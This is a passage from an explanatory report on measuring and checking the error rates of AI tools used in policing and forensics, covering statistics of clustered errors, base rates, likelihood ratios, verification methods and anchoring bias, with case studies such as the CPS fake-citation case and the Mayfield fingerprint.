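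Errors also tend to occur together, for example when a model confuses two people early in a report and then gets everything about both of them wrong. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the US legal battle over TikTok and asked questions a reporter might ask. Of the 40 responses, 28 contained no hallucinations. The faulty responses averaged four hallucinations each for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. The sample was small and one person labelled it. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a much larger collection of Arabic answers, only 22.1 percent of the 1,789 hallucinated answers contained more than one error. A force should therefore measure how often errors occur together in its own reports.

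Clustering reduces the amount of information in a test. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per report and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same report go together. ρ is 0 when the claims are independent and 1 when all the claims in a report are right or wrong together. Suppose a force checks 4,000 claims from 100 reports, 40 from each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + (39 × 0.1) = 4.9, so the 4,000 claims carry as much information as about 816 independent ones (4,000/4.9). If ρ were 1, they would carry as much as 100 independent claims.

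The loss can be even greater in real tests of language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the margin of error, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Clustering does help the people who use the reports, because it concentrates the errors in fewer reports. With 1 percent of claims wrong and ρ at 0.1, a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) predicts that about 15 percent of reports would contain an error, instead of 33 percent. Those reports would average nearly three errors each.

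Researchers disagree somewhat about how to calculate a bound from clustered claims. Kaur warns against putting the reduced sample size into the exact binomial method, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modelling the clustering directly. Anglin's simulations support using a reduced sample size in two of the other methods, provided the tester also corrects for having few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for one common correction.

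A test with no errors gives no estimate of ρ, so the safest course is to count reports rather than claims. If all 4,000 claims are correct, treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 0.075 percent on the error rate per claim. Counting the 100 reports gives an upper bound of 3 percent on the share of reports with an error, which is weaker but doesn't assume the claims are independent.

Running the same recording ten times does not provide ten independent tests either. Swofford and colleagues note that software with fixed logic gives the same result, right or wrong, every time it receives the same input. A generative model's answers may vary, but they are still correlated, so *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgments by one model. Miller recommends averaging the repeated answers to each question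 and treating that average as one result.

Kaur gives an example of how confusing the units can become. In tests of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, four of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95 percent range for that rate is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the published figures don't include how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would want to know the rate per response, since it measures how often they would receive a harmful one.

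### How rare the target is

As the bullet comparisons showed, a reported match is more likely to be wrong when true matches are rarer. Suppose a matching tool performs as well as the examiners in the 2011 fingerprint study, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a detection rate (the share of true matches it reports) of 92.5 percent. Only one in 1,000 of the people it checks is the right one. In a million comparisons:

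- 1,000 involve the right person, and the tool reports 925 of them as matches.
- 999,000 involve someone else, and the tool wrongly reports 999 of them as matches.

Only 925 of the 1,924 reported matches, about 48 percent, are correct. If the false positive rate were really 0.3 percent, about 24 percent of reported matches would be correct.

The same thing happens when a model searches for something rare in a large collection of text. If 100 of 100,000 recorded prison calls contain a threat, a model with these error rates would flag about 92 of them and 100 harmless calls.

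PCAST expresses the calculation as a formula:

share of matches that are correct = BF/(BF + POR)

BF is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, here 0.925/0.001 = 925. POR is the odds against a true match before the test, here 999 to 1. PCAST notes that some statisticians would set POR at 1 for a comparison with a single suspect, which assumes that the suspect is as likely as not to be the source. When searching a database of 100,000 people, they would set it at 100,000, and fewer than 1 percent of matches would then be correct.

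A false positive rate of 0.1 percent is the chance of a match if the suspect is innocent. Concluding from it that a match is 99.9 percent certain confuses this with the chance that the suspect is innocent if there is a match. Evett, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US*, call this mistake the transposed conditional. It is also called the prosecutor's fallacy, but they say that defence lawyers, judges and journalists regularly make it too.

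### Likelihood ratios

The 925 in this calculation is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is under two competing explanations. A reported match is 925 times as probable if the two samples come from the same person as if they come from different people. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it:

1/999 × 925 = 0.93, or about 48 percent

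Some forensic statisticians want examiners to report likelihood ratios without first declaring a match. Morrison, Kaye and colleagues (2016), in *A comment on the PCAST report*, argue that PCAST's approach discards information. Most comparisons produce a measurement on a continuous scale, and an examiner has to pick a cut-off to turn it into "match" or "non-match". Suppose face-recognition software reports a match at any score of 0.60 or more. Scores of 0.59 and 0.61 lead to opposite conclusions even though they are almost the same evidence, while 0.61 and 0.95 lead to the same conclusion. The likelihood ratio could be close to 1 for scores of 0.59 and 0.61 and in the thousands for 0.95.

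An inconclusive answer can also be evidence. In the 2022 bullet study, examiners gave the inconclusive answer "level C" ten times as often when the guns were different as when they were the same, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of different guns.

Evett and colleagues go further and call weighing evidence by error rates "overly restrictive and misconceived". In their view, the scientist should assess how probable the observations are under the prosecution's account and under the defence's, and the jury should decide how probable each account is. They accept that this requires judgment, since nobody has a perfect survey of, say, the glass fragments on the clothes of people like the suspect in the right town and month. They also think software only seems to remove this judgment, because the people who wrote it have already made the choices.

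In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), NIST statisticians Lund and Iyer object that those choices can change the answer. They point out that even career statisticians cannot identify one correct model for turning data into probabilities. The theory behind the formula also concerns one person updating their own beliefs and does not justify a juror's use of an expert's ratio. Lund and Iyer would let experts report a likelihood ratio along with the range of values that other reasonable assumptions would give. Supporters replied in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018) that everyone already agrees a decision maker should not accept the expert's figure without further thought. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to use likelihood ratios than about how much uncertainty to report with them.

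The debate continues despite newer standards. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), an international standard on interpreting evidence, covers opinions based on either human judgment or statistical models. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) calls the likelihood ratio "the logically correct framework". PCAST thought Bayesian calculations would be hard to use in court because people disagree widely about the odds before the test, and many jurors may not understand how those odds affect the result.

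The choice matters little for a tool that gives yes-or-no answers, because the likelihood ratio comes directly from the two error rates. It matters more for a tool that produces scores, but a tester still needs cases with known answers to find out how often each score occurs when the people are the same and when they are different. A transcription model's own probability for "Mill Street" can't replace those cases, because it reflects how common the name was in the training data as well as the sound on the recording. An investigator who combined that probability with other evidence could count the name's popularity as evidence of what the caller said.

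### Setting a limit from the costs

PCAST wrote that a reliable method's false positive rate should "certainly" be below 5 percent, and perhaps much lower for some uses. *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017) objects that PCAST did not explain where the figure came from. If a tool had a 5 percent false positive rate and detected 92.5 percent of true matches, about 95 percent of the matches it reported would be correct when half of the people it checked were true matches. If only one in 1,000 were, less than 2 percent would be correct. In its later addendum, PCAST more helpfully says that the acceptable error rate depends on context.

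The costs of the two possible mistakes provide that context. Let q be the probability that the output is right, W the cost of acting on it when it is wrong, and F the cost of failing to act when it is right. Acting is better if (1 − q) × W is less than q × F, which means

q > W/(W + F)

Suppose a match suggests that a missing person is at a certain address. Sending a patrol car is easy to reverse, and the worst likely result of a mistake is a wasted trip. If leaving a person in danger is 20 times as bad as a wasted trip, police should send the car whenever q, the probability that the match is correct, is above 1/21, or about 5 percent.

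Now suppose officers are considering arresting a suspect identified by the match. A person who is wrongfully arrested may lose their job or custody of their children, and a later release does not undo that. If a wrongful arrest is 20 times as bad as a delay in arresting the right person, q has to be above 20/21, or about 95 percent. A match that is 48 percent likely to be correct is therefore enough to justify sending the car but falls far short of justifying the arrest.

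These limits can be turned into a maximum false positive rate and a number of tests, again assuming a detection rate of 92.5 percent:

| Step | Chance that it is the right person before the match | Highest acceptable false positive rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a car | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | about 160 |
| Make an arrest | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | about 65,000 |
| Make an arrest | 1 in 10 | 0.5% | about 580 |

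Independent evidence that narrows the field to ten people reduces the number of tests needed from about 65,000 to 580. Finding such evidence will usually be easier than improving the tool a hundredfold. A witness who saw the AI's result before naming the suspect would not count, because their evidence would not be independent.

The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, and a police chief and a defence lawyer would probably choose different ratios. Stating the ratio at least lets them argue about that choice, which is hidden when only a 5 percent limit is given. Whatever the ratio, an officer also needs legal grounds for an arrest.

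The same approach works for deciding whether to approve a tool at all. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to have an unacceptable harm rate of 1 percent or an acceptable one of 0.5 percent. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the regulator needs 915 clean tests, about three times the 299 that give an upper bound of 1 percent. A model with the unacceptable rate would pass all 299 tests about 5 percent of the time, and one with the acceptable rate would pass them about 22 percent of the time. Passing all 299 therefore favours the acceptable rate by only about 4.5 to 1, and this regulator needs 100 to 1.

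Careless use of upper bounds can distort these decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that bounds chosen out of caution may backfire in later calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several of them compounds the pessimism. A dispatcher who assumed the worst about every figure might never send the car. It is better to start from the best estimates and then check whether the decision would change at the bound. If it would, the force needs more tests or a less drastic step.

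Some error limits are too low to establish by testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 cases, a tester would need about 300,000 cases without that error. For errors that rare and serious, a force would have to rely on other safeguards, such as checking each output against the original recording.

### Comparison with current practice

The main objection to any fixed limit on the error rate is that people make mistakes too. Suppose call-takers write down the wrong address in 3 percent of emergency calls and a transcription tool does so in 2 percent. A police force that waits for a tool with a 1 percent error rate will meanwhile send officers to 100 more wrong addresses per 10,000 calls than if it had used the existing one. Delay can also leave recordings unheard when there are too few staff to listen to them.

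This is a good argument against a limit that ignores the alternative. The cost formulas already allow for delay, which is why the limit for sending a car is so much looser than the one for an arrest. But the comparison with people requires a measured human error rate, which often doesn't exist. Judicature's *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence* says that tests do not provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that American courts have admitted. Similarly, a police force that has never checked its call-takers' notes against the recordings doesn't know whether their error rate is 3 percent or 0.3 percent.

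The human error rate should be measured with the usual safeguards in place, such as a check by a second examiner. Kaminar, writing for a prosecutors' association, criticises PCAST's chosen studies for leaving out this check. A tool has to beat the checked human rate, and its own error rate should be measured after whatever review its output will receive.

Showing that a tool is better than people can take more data than showing that it meets a fixed limit. Kaur calculates that if one system has an error rate of 1 percent and another has half that, a test needs about 3,700 cases per system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Miller recommends giving both the same questions, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. In his example, this cuts the variance of the measured difference by a third.

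A force could do this by running the tool alongside its call-takers for a few months while officers act only on the call-takers' notes. Afterwards, people who don't know which version came from the tool would check both against the recordings. This would supply the missing human error rate without exposing callers to an untested tool.

A person and a model with the same error rate can cause different amounts of harm. A call-taker who mishears a local accent affects only the calls she answers. If 100 police forces use the same model, and it turns "Mill Street" into "Hill Street" in that accent, all 100 will make the mistake, and a second force that runs the recording again may seem to confirm it. The supplier can also correct a shared model everywhere at once, while retraining call-takers in 100 forces would take years, but someone must first notice the fault and report it.

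An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate for some groups. If the tool gets the address wrong in 1 percent of calls from nine-tenths of callers and 11 percent of calls from the rest, its overall rate is 2 percent. That is better than the call-takers' 3 percent, but if the call-takers' rate was the same for everyone, the remaining tenth of callers are now almost four times as likely to have help sent to the wrong place. The earlier findings on speakers with aphasia and on voting questions in Spanish suggest that such gaps are realistic. To show a rate of at most 1 percent for each group, a force needs about 300 error-free tests per group. A sample of 300 calls in total would include only about 30 from the callers most at risk.

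## How to check a single output before acting on it

A tool that meets its error limit will still be wrong sometimes. An investigator can't tell from a 1 percent error rate whether the transcript in front of her is wrong, so she has to check the transcript itself. How much she can learn depends on whether there is anything besides the model to check it against.

### What can be verified without trusting the model

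In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The conjecture was that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the method. That week the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that he had not verified the proof himself but that the hypothesis was "toast".

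OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof-checking program tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A proof that passes is sound no matter how often the model gets other proofs wrong, and readers don't have to understand it to rely on it. Anthropic released its own Lean-checked refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on a site that labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

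Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that people still have to check what the formal statement means. Fortnow noted that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker limit on the running time than its paper does, so it does not confirm the paper's exact figure. Even simple statements can be hard to write in Lean. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), he describes a step that is very complicated to formalise, though it was so obvious that he had left it out of an earlier account of a proof. Most claims in a police report could not be written in Lean at all.

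A face restored from a blurred frame is among the hardest outputs to check. The enhancer added details that the camera didn't record, so comparing the face with the frame can't show whether those details are right. A sharp photograph from another camera might, but an investigator who had one wouldn't need the restoration.

Most outputs fall between the proof and the face:

| Output | What to check it against | What the check may leave open |
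|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A proof-checking program | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Cited judgment | The law reports | Whether the judgment supports the argument |
| Case summary | The case file | Whether the summary leaves out something important |
| Transcript | The recording | Words that noise has drowned out |
| Inferred motive | Messages, witnesses, the person's own account | Often the motive itself |
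| Restored face | Nothing in the original frame | Whether it is the right face |

### Tracing each claim to its source

The most direct check is to split the output into claims and compare each one with its source. The reviewer finds the relevant passage, checks the names and numbers, and asks whether the claim is broader or more certain than the passage. This catches invented sources, altered values and omitted qualifiers such as "probably". In the Android study, it would have shown that Llama gave no valid citations.

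Tracing does not catch mistakes in the source, and it can reveal omissions only if the reviewer also reads the rest of the file. It can also miss a change of emphasis. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes an assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother. The officer asked for a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Even if every fact had matched the interviews, the wording and emphasis would have come from the model, when such a statement is meant to tell the court what the victim or family wants to say.

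Tracing also takes time. At two minutes per claim, checking a summary with 40 claims would take 80 minutes, which might be longer than an officer would take to write it. A reviewer with little time should start with the claims that the next step depends on, such as the address if the next step is sending a car.

### Limiting the model to an evidence file

Tracing a claim is quicker if the software records its source. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches documents for passages relevant to a question, and the model answers from those passages.

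*CHARLIE* (Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the forensic institute of the civil police in Brazil's Federal District. The system splits reports into passages of about 1,000 tokens, finds the 100 most similar to the question and uses another model to narrow them to 25. The language model answers from those passages, and the system stores each result with a link to its source document. To extract ten details from each of 2,000 accident reports, it would run 20,000 small queries, which makes it less likely to mix up facts from different reports. Carneiro and colleagues assessed the system through case studies rather than standard benchmarks, so they show that it can handle thousands of reports but not how often it gets a detail wrong.

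Models do much better when they are given the right document. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for short biographies of little-known people. When the models had the person's Wikipedia page, the small model Qwen3-4B did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Chen and colleagues gave the models the right page, but in practice the search may not find it. A fact in the 26th most relevant passage never reaches the Brazilian system's language model, so when an answer omits a fact, that is only weak evidence that the file lacks it. Models also make unsupported claims about documents they do have, as they did in the Android study. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let two older models search up to three times before answering. The share of answers in which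 every claim was supported ranged from 56 to 76 percent. These figures are rough because each set had only 60 questions and each model graded its own claims.

### Asking the model again

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently the next time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and that disagreement alone would have been a good reason to distrust all three. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. They sampled several answers to the same question and used a model to group the ones that meant the same thing, so that "Mill Street" and "he lives on Mill Street" would count as one answer. They then measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups:

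H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If a model transcribes the muffled call ten times and writes "Mill Street" every time, H is 0. If it writes "Mill Street" nine times and "Hill Street" once, H is 0.33. If it writes five different names twice each, H is 1.61, and the investigator should assume that the recording isn't enough to determine the name.

A low value does not show that the name is right, because a model can mistranscribe a name spoken with an accent the same way every time. The method also needs some randomness in the output, because a program with randomness switched off may produce the same output each time.

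Averaging repeated scores can also help when a model grades claims. Chen and colleagues asked models to score each claim in a biography five times, and the average gave better results than a single score.

### Asking a second model

A second model can compare a claim with its source in seconds. Its approval is worth little, however, if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both models will accept a false claim:

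P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' written answers, both will accept 3.25 percent.

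Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models and found that up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Many of the test claims were false by design, because the researchers had paired statements with their opposites. The share would be lower for a report that was mostly accurate. But the models judged fixed statements, and the researchers think errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's writing.

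Other studies found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found more overlap among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Pramana* (2026), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The figure was 87 percent in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). In that study, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority did not always choose the correct answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent judges.

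Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different developers did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. Their tests used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing different model families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Accuracy mattered more than variety, so a police force would usually do better to choose the most accurate checker than the least similar one. That checker need not be a large model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, small programs trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

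A police force can find some of the errors two models share, even if it doesn't know the right answers. It gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "the call came before midnight" and "the call came at midnight or later". Exactly one of these is true, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues give an example in which two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test reveals those 6 but misses the other 4, in which at least one model rejected the true statement, as a model might when it is confidently wrong.

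A lookup that doesn't use a language model avoids shared errors altogether. To find out whether a judgment exists, a lawyer should search a database of judgments instead of asking another chatbot.

### Deleting the claims most likely to be wrong

The checks so far give an investigator reasons to trust or doubt a claim, but no probability that the whole output is correct. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a method that does. It deletes doubtful claims until what remains has a stated chance, such as 80 percent, of being entirely correct. It works as follows:

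1. Collect n past outputs of the same kind, split them into claims, and have people label each claim true or false.
2. Score every claim for how likely it is to be true. In one version, the model writes five more answers, and the score is the number of them that contain the claim.
3. For each past output, find the lowest cut-off that would have removed all its false claims.
4. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest. If α is the acceptable chance of an error, choose the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Statisticians call this the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/n quantile.
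5. Score the claims in the new output and delete any that fall below the chosen cut-off.

Suppose a police force has labelled nine summaries of emergency calls and wants an 80 percent chance that the next one will contain no false claims. Their cut-offs, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The formula gives ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the force uses the eighth, 0.70. The next summary has four claims:

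| Claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The caller was near Mill Street. | 0.95 | Kept |
| His brother had the car. | 0.80 | Kept |
| He would stay until Friday. | 0.60 | Deleted |
| He was alone. | 0.30 | Deleted |

The new summary also has a lowest safe cut-off, but nobody knows what it is. If the new call is like the other nine, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. There is therefore an 8 in 10 chance that it is no higher than 0.70, in which case deleting everything below 0.70 removes every false claim.

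The method works even if the scores are inaccurate, but it deletes more true claims when they are poor. The number of labelled examples limits how high the target can be. With nine examples, a 95 percent target would require the tenth cut-off, which doesn't exist. The force would need at least 19 examples for a 95 percent target and 99 for a 99 percent target.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 examples of each task, which they labelled by hand. It raised the share of entirely correct biographies from about 25 percent to about 80 percent but removed around half of the claims. For mathematics problems, it raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed only about a tenth of the claims.

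### Why the guarantee may not cover the case at hand

The stated probability is an average over cases like the labelled ones, so it can hide poor results on muffled calls. If nine-tenths of a force's calls are clear, and its filtered summaries are entirely correct for 97 percent of those but only 27 percent of the muffled ones, the force meets a 90 percent target. But an investigator with a muffled call has a summary that probably contains an error. Calibrating separately on muffled calls would help, but it would require labelling enough of them.

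It is also an average over the sets of labelled examples the force might have collected. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, using one half to set the cut-off and the other to test it, the share of correct outputs had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A force that aimed for 80 percent with so few examples could easily end up nearer 70.

The guarantee can fail if the new case differs from the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to claims from other models. The share of entirely correct outputs sometimes fell below the target, especially for mathematics. They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the more they replaced, the further the results fell. A force would therefore have to label new examples after any change that calls for a retest, such as a new model.

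Chen and colleagues could restore the target by adding enough plausible false claims to the calibration examples too, but the method then left many more outputs blank. A blank output counts as correct because it contains no false claims. In Rehman and Yeh's tests with a 95 percent target, 96 to 97 percent of answers counted as fully supported, but the method kept only 4 to 31 percent of the claims and left 49 to 90 percent of the answers blank. If 90 of 100 answers are blank and 96 count as correct, only 6 of the 10 remaining answers are correct. A supplier that advertises such a guarantee should also publish the share of blank answers and the accuracy of the rest.

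Later work deals with some of these problems. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of reasoning, where deleting one step can leave the next without support. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts conformal prediction, the statistical technique behind the method, to new cases that differ from the calibration examples. Neither approach can restore a fact the model left out. Deletion can also make a summary more misleading, since it may remove a true but low-scoring claim that supports an alibi.

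### Human review and the Crown Prosecution Service case

A person can notice what automatic checks miss, such as a claim that makes no sense in context. But this only helps if someone does the review, and a recent English case shows that people can fail to do even an easy check.

Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes how the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, reviewed its decision to charge a boy over an alleged offence when he was 11. His solicitors had asked it to reconsider. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the case. Her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 judgment called *R v J*. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. On 7 October the CPS disclosed her reasons to the boy's lawyers, who found that *R v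 J* did not exist.

The prosecutor said that she had meant a real 2009 decision, *R v JTB*. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had cited were not in that decision either. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but upheld the decision to prosecute. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges concluded the principles were not wrong in law, whatever their source.

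The judgment does not identify the source of the false citation. The Guardian understands that it came from an AI summary in an internet search, and the CPS attributed it to online legal research. The CPS told the newspaper that its policy forbids using AI to make legal decisions and requires human checks for accuracy. Searching for the citation in a database of judgments would have taken minutes, but the error went uncorrected for more than five months, despite a senior colleague's review. The colleague may have been checking the decision and assumed that the prosecutor had checked the law. Earlier in 2026, the CPS had admitted citing hallucinated cases in an extradition appeal, where the errors came to light before the hearing.

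Such mistakes have happened repeatedly. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny. In a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by 28 October. Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

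False citations are also among the easiest errors to catch, because a reviewer can check whether the cited judgment exists. Deciding what a muffled voice said is harder, and reading the model's transcript first may bias what the reviewer hears.

### When a check can replace validation

A lawyer who has read the judgment and found the passage doesn't need to know how often the model invents cases. The error rate affects only how much time she wastes looking for cases that don't exist. Likewise, an investigator who can clearly hear "Mill Street" on the recording can rely on her own ears.

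Checking that covers only part of what matters can't replace validation. In the earlier example of 100,000 prison calls, officers could listen to the 192 calls the model flagged and discard the 100 false alarms. Nobody would listen to the other 99,808, about eight of which contain a threat. Only a test on calls with known contents can show how many threats the model is likely to miss. Checking the statements in a case summary has the same weakness, because the summary may leave out a witness.

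Sometimes there is no time to check an output. A police dispatcher who receives a model's transcript of an emergency call may have to send a car immediately, so the police force needs to know beforehand how often the model gets addresses wrong. If the recording is too muffled to make out the street name, the force also needs to know the model's error rate on equally muffled calls.

Validation is the only evidence available for a restored face, and it can show how often such faces mislead people but not whether this one does. Inferred motives often lack even that evidence, because testers rarely know for certain why somebody made a search or deleted a message and so can't measure the error rate. An investigator can treat an inferred motive as a question to look into, but not as a finding.

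A force that relies on checking needs proof that somebody checked. It could require the reviewer to attach the evidence for each claim the decision depends on, such as the time in the recording or the page of the judgment, which nobody could have attached for *R v J*.

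## How fabricated detail anchors investigators and how to prevent it

An investigator who reads "Mill Street" in a model's transcript and then plays the muffled call may hear "Mill Street" because she has just read it. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) tested this effect in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, using an emergency call from a New Zealand murder case. Listeners rarely heard the disputed words unprompted, but many heard them once the researchers had suggested them. Replaying a recording is therefore a weaker check for someone who has already read the transcript.

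### Anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias

Anchoring is the pull of a first piece of information on later judgments, even when that information is wrong. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, although everyone had watched the number come from a wheel.

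Legal training doesn't prevent anchoring. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave 52 German legal professionals a shoplifting case and a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. The participants rolled the dice, considered whether the sentence in months should be higher or lower than the total, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled a 3 gave 5.3 months on average, and those who rolled a 9 gave 7.8.

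Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and favour evidence that fits an existing belief. An officer who thinks the caller lives on Mill Street may look for his car there and treat any similar car as evidence that he does.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's answer despite better evidence, or to miss a problem because the computer didn't flag it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

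### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI, whose computer search returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner identified the print as his, and two colleagues and a court-appointed examiner agreed. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before the FBI withdrew the identification. Spanish police had matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud.

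*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2006) found that as many as ten points in the two prints matched in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. Such a close resemblance between different people's prints is extraordinarily rare, but a search of millions of prints is more likely to find one.

The resemblance only partly explained the error. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the examiners could have avoided it by applying accepted principles more rigorously. Their reasoning was circular, because details in Mayfield's clear prints suggested features in the blurred print from Madrid, which they then counted as further matches. An enhancer can lead to the same circular reasoning if an investigator looks at the sharpened number plate first and then finds its digits in the blurred original.

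Agreement among several examiners was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the later ones knew that a colleague had already made the identification. Spanish police told the FBI in April that the prints did not match, but the bureau stood by its conclusion.

In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the case to test five experienced examiners. Each received a pair of prints that he or she had judged a match about five years earlier. A colleague presented it as the pair the FBI had got wrong and asked for an opinion based only on the prints. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, a fourth said there was not enough information to decide, and only one repeated the original conclusion. Five people are too few to establish how common such reversals are, and the suggestion was unusually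 strong. But each examiner was compared with his or her own earlier judgment, so differences in skill between examiners cannot explain the result.

### How the order of a list changes decisions

A computer's ranking is a subtler suggestion than a colleague's remark. When an examiner searches a fingerprint database, the software lists the most similar prints, starting with the closest.

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether a print's position on a candidate list affects examiners. They slipped 3,680 lists of 15 candidates into the normal work of 23 examiners, which gave each examiner 160 lists and made 55,200 comparisons in all. The researchers knew which print was the true match and varied its position on the list.

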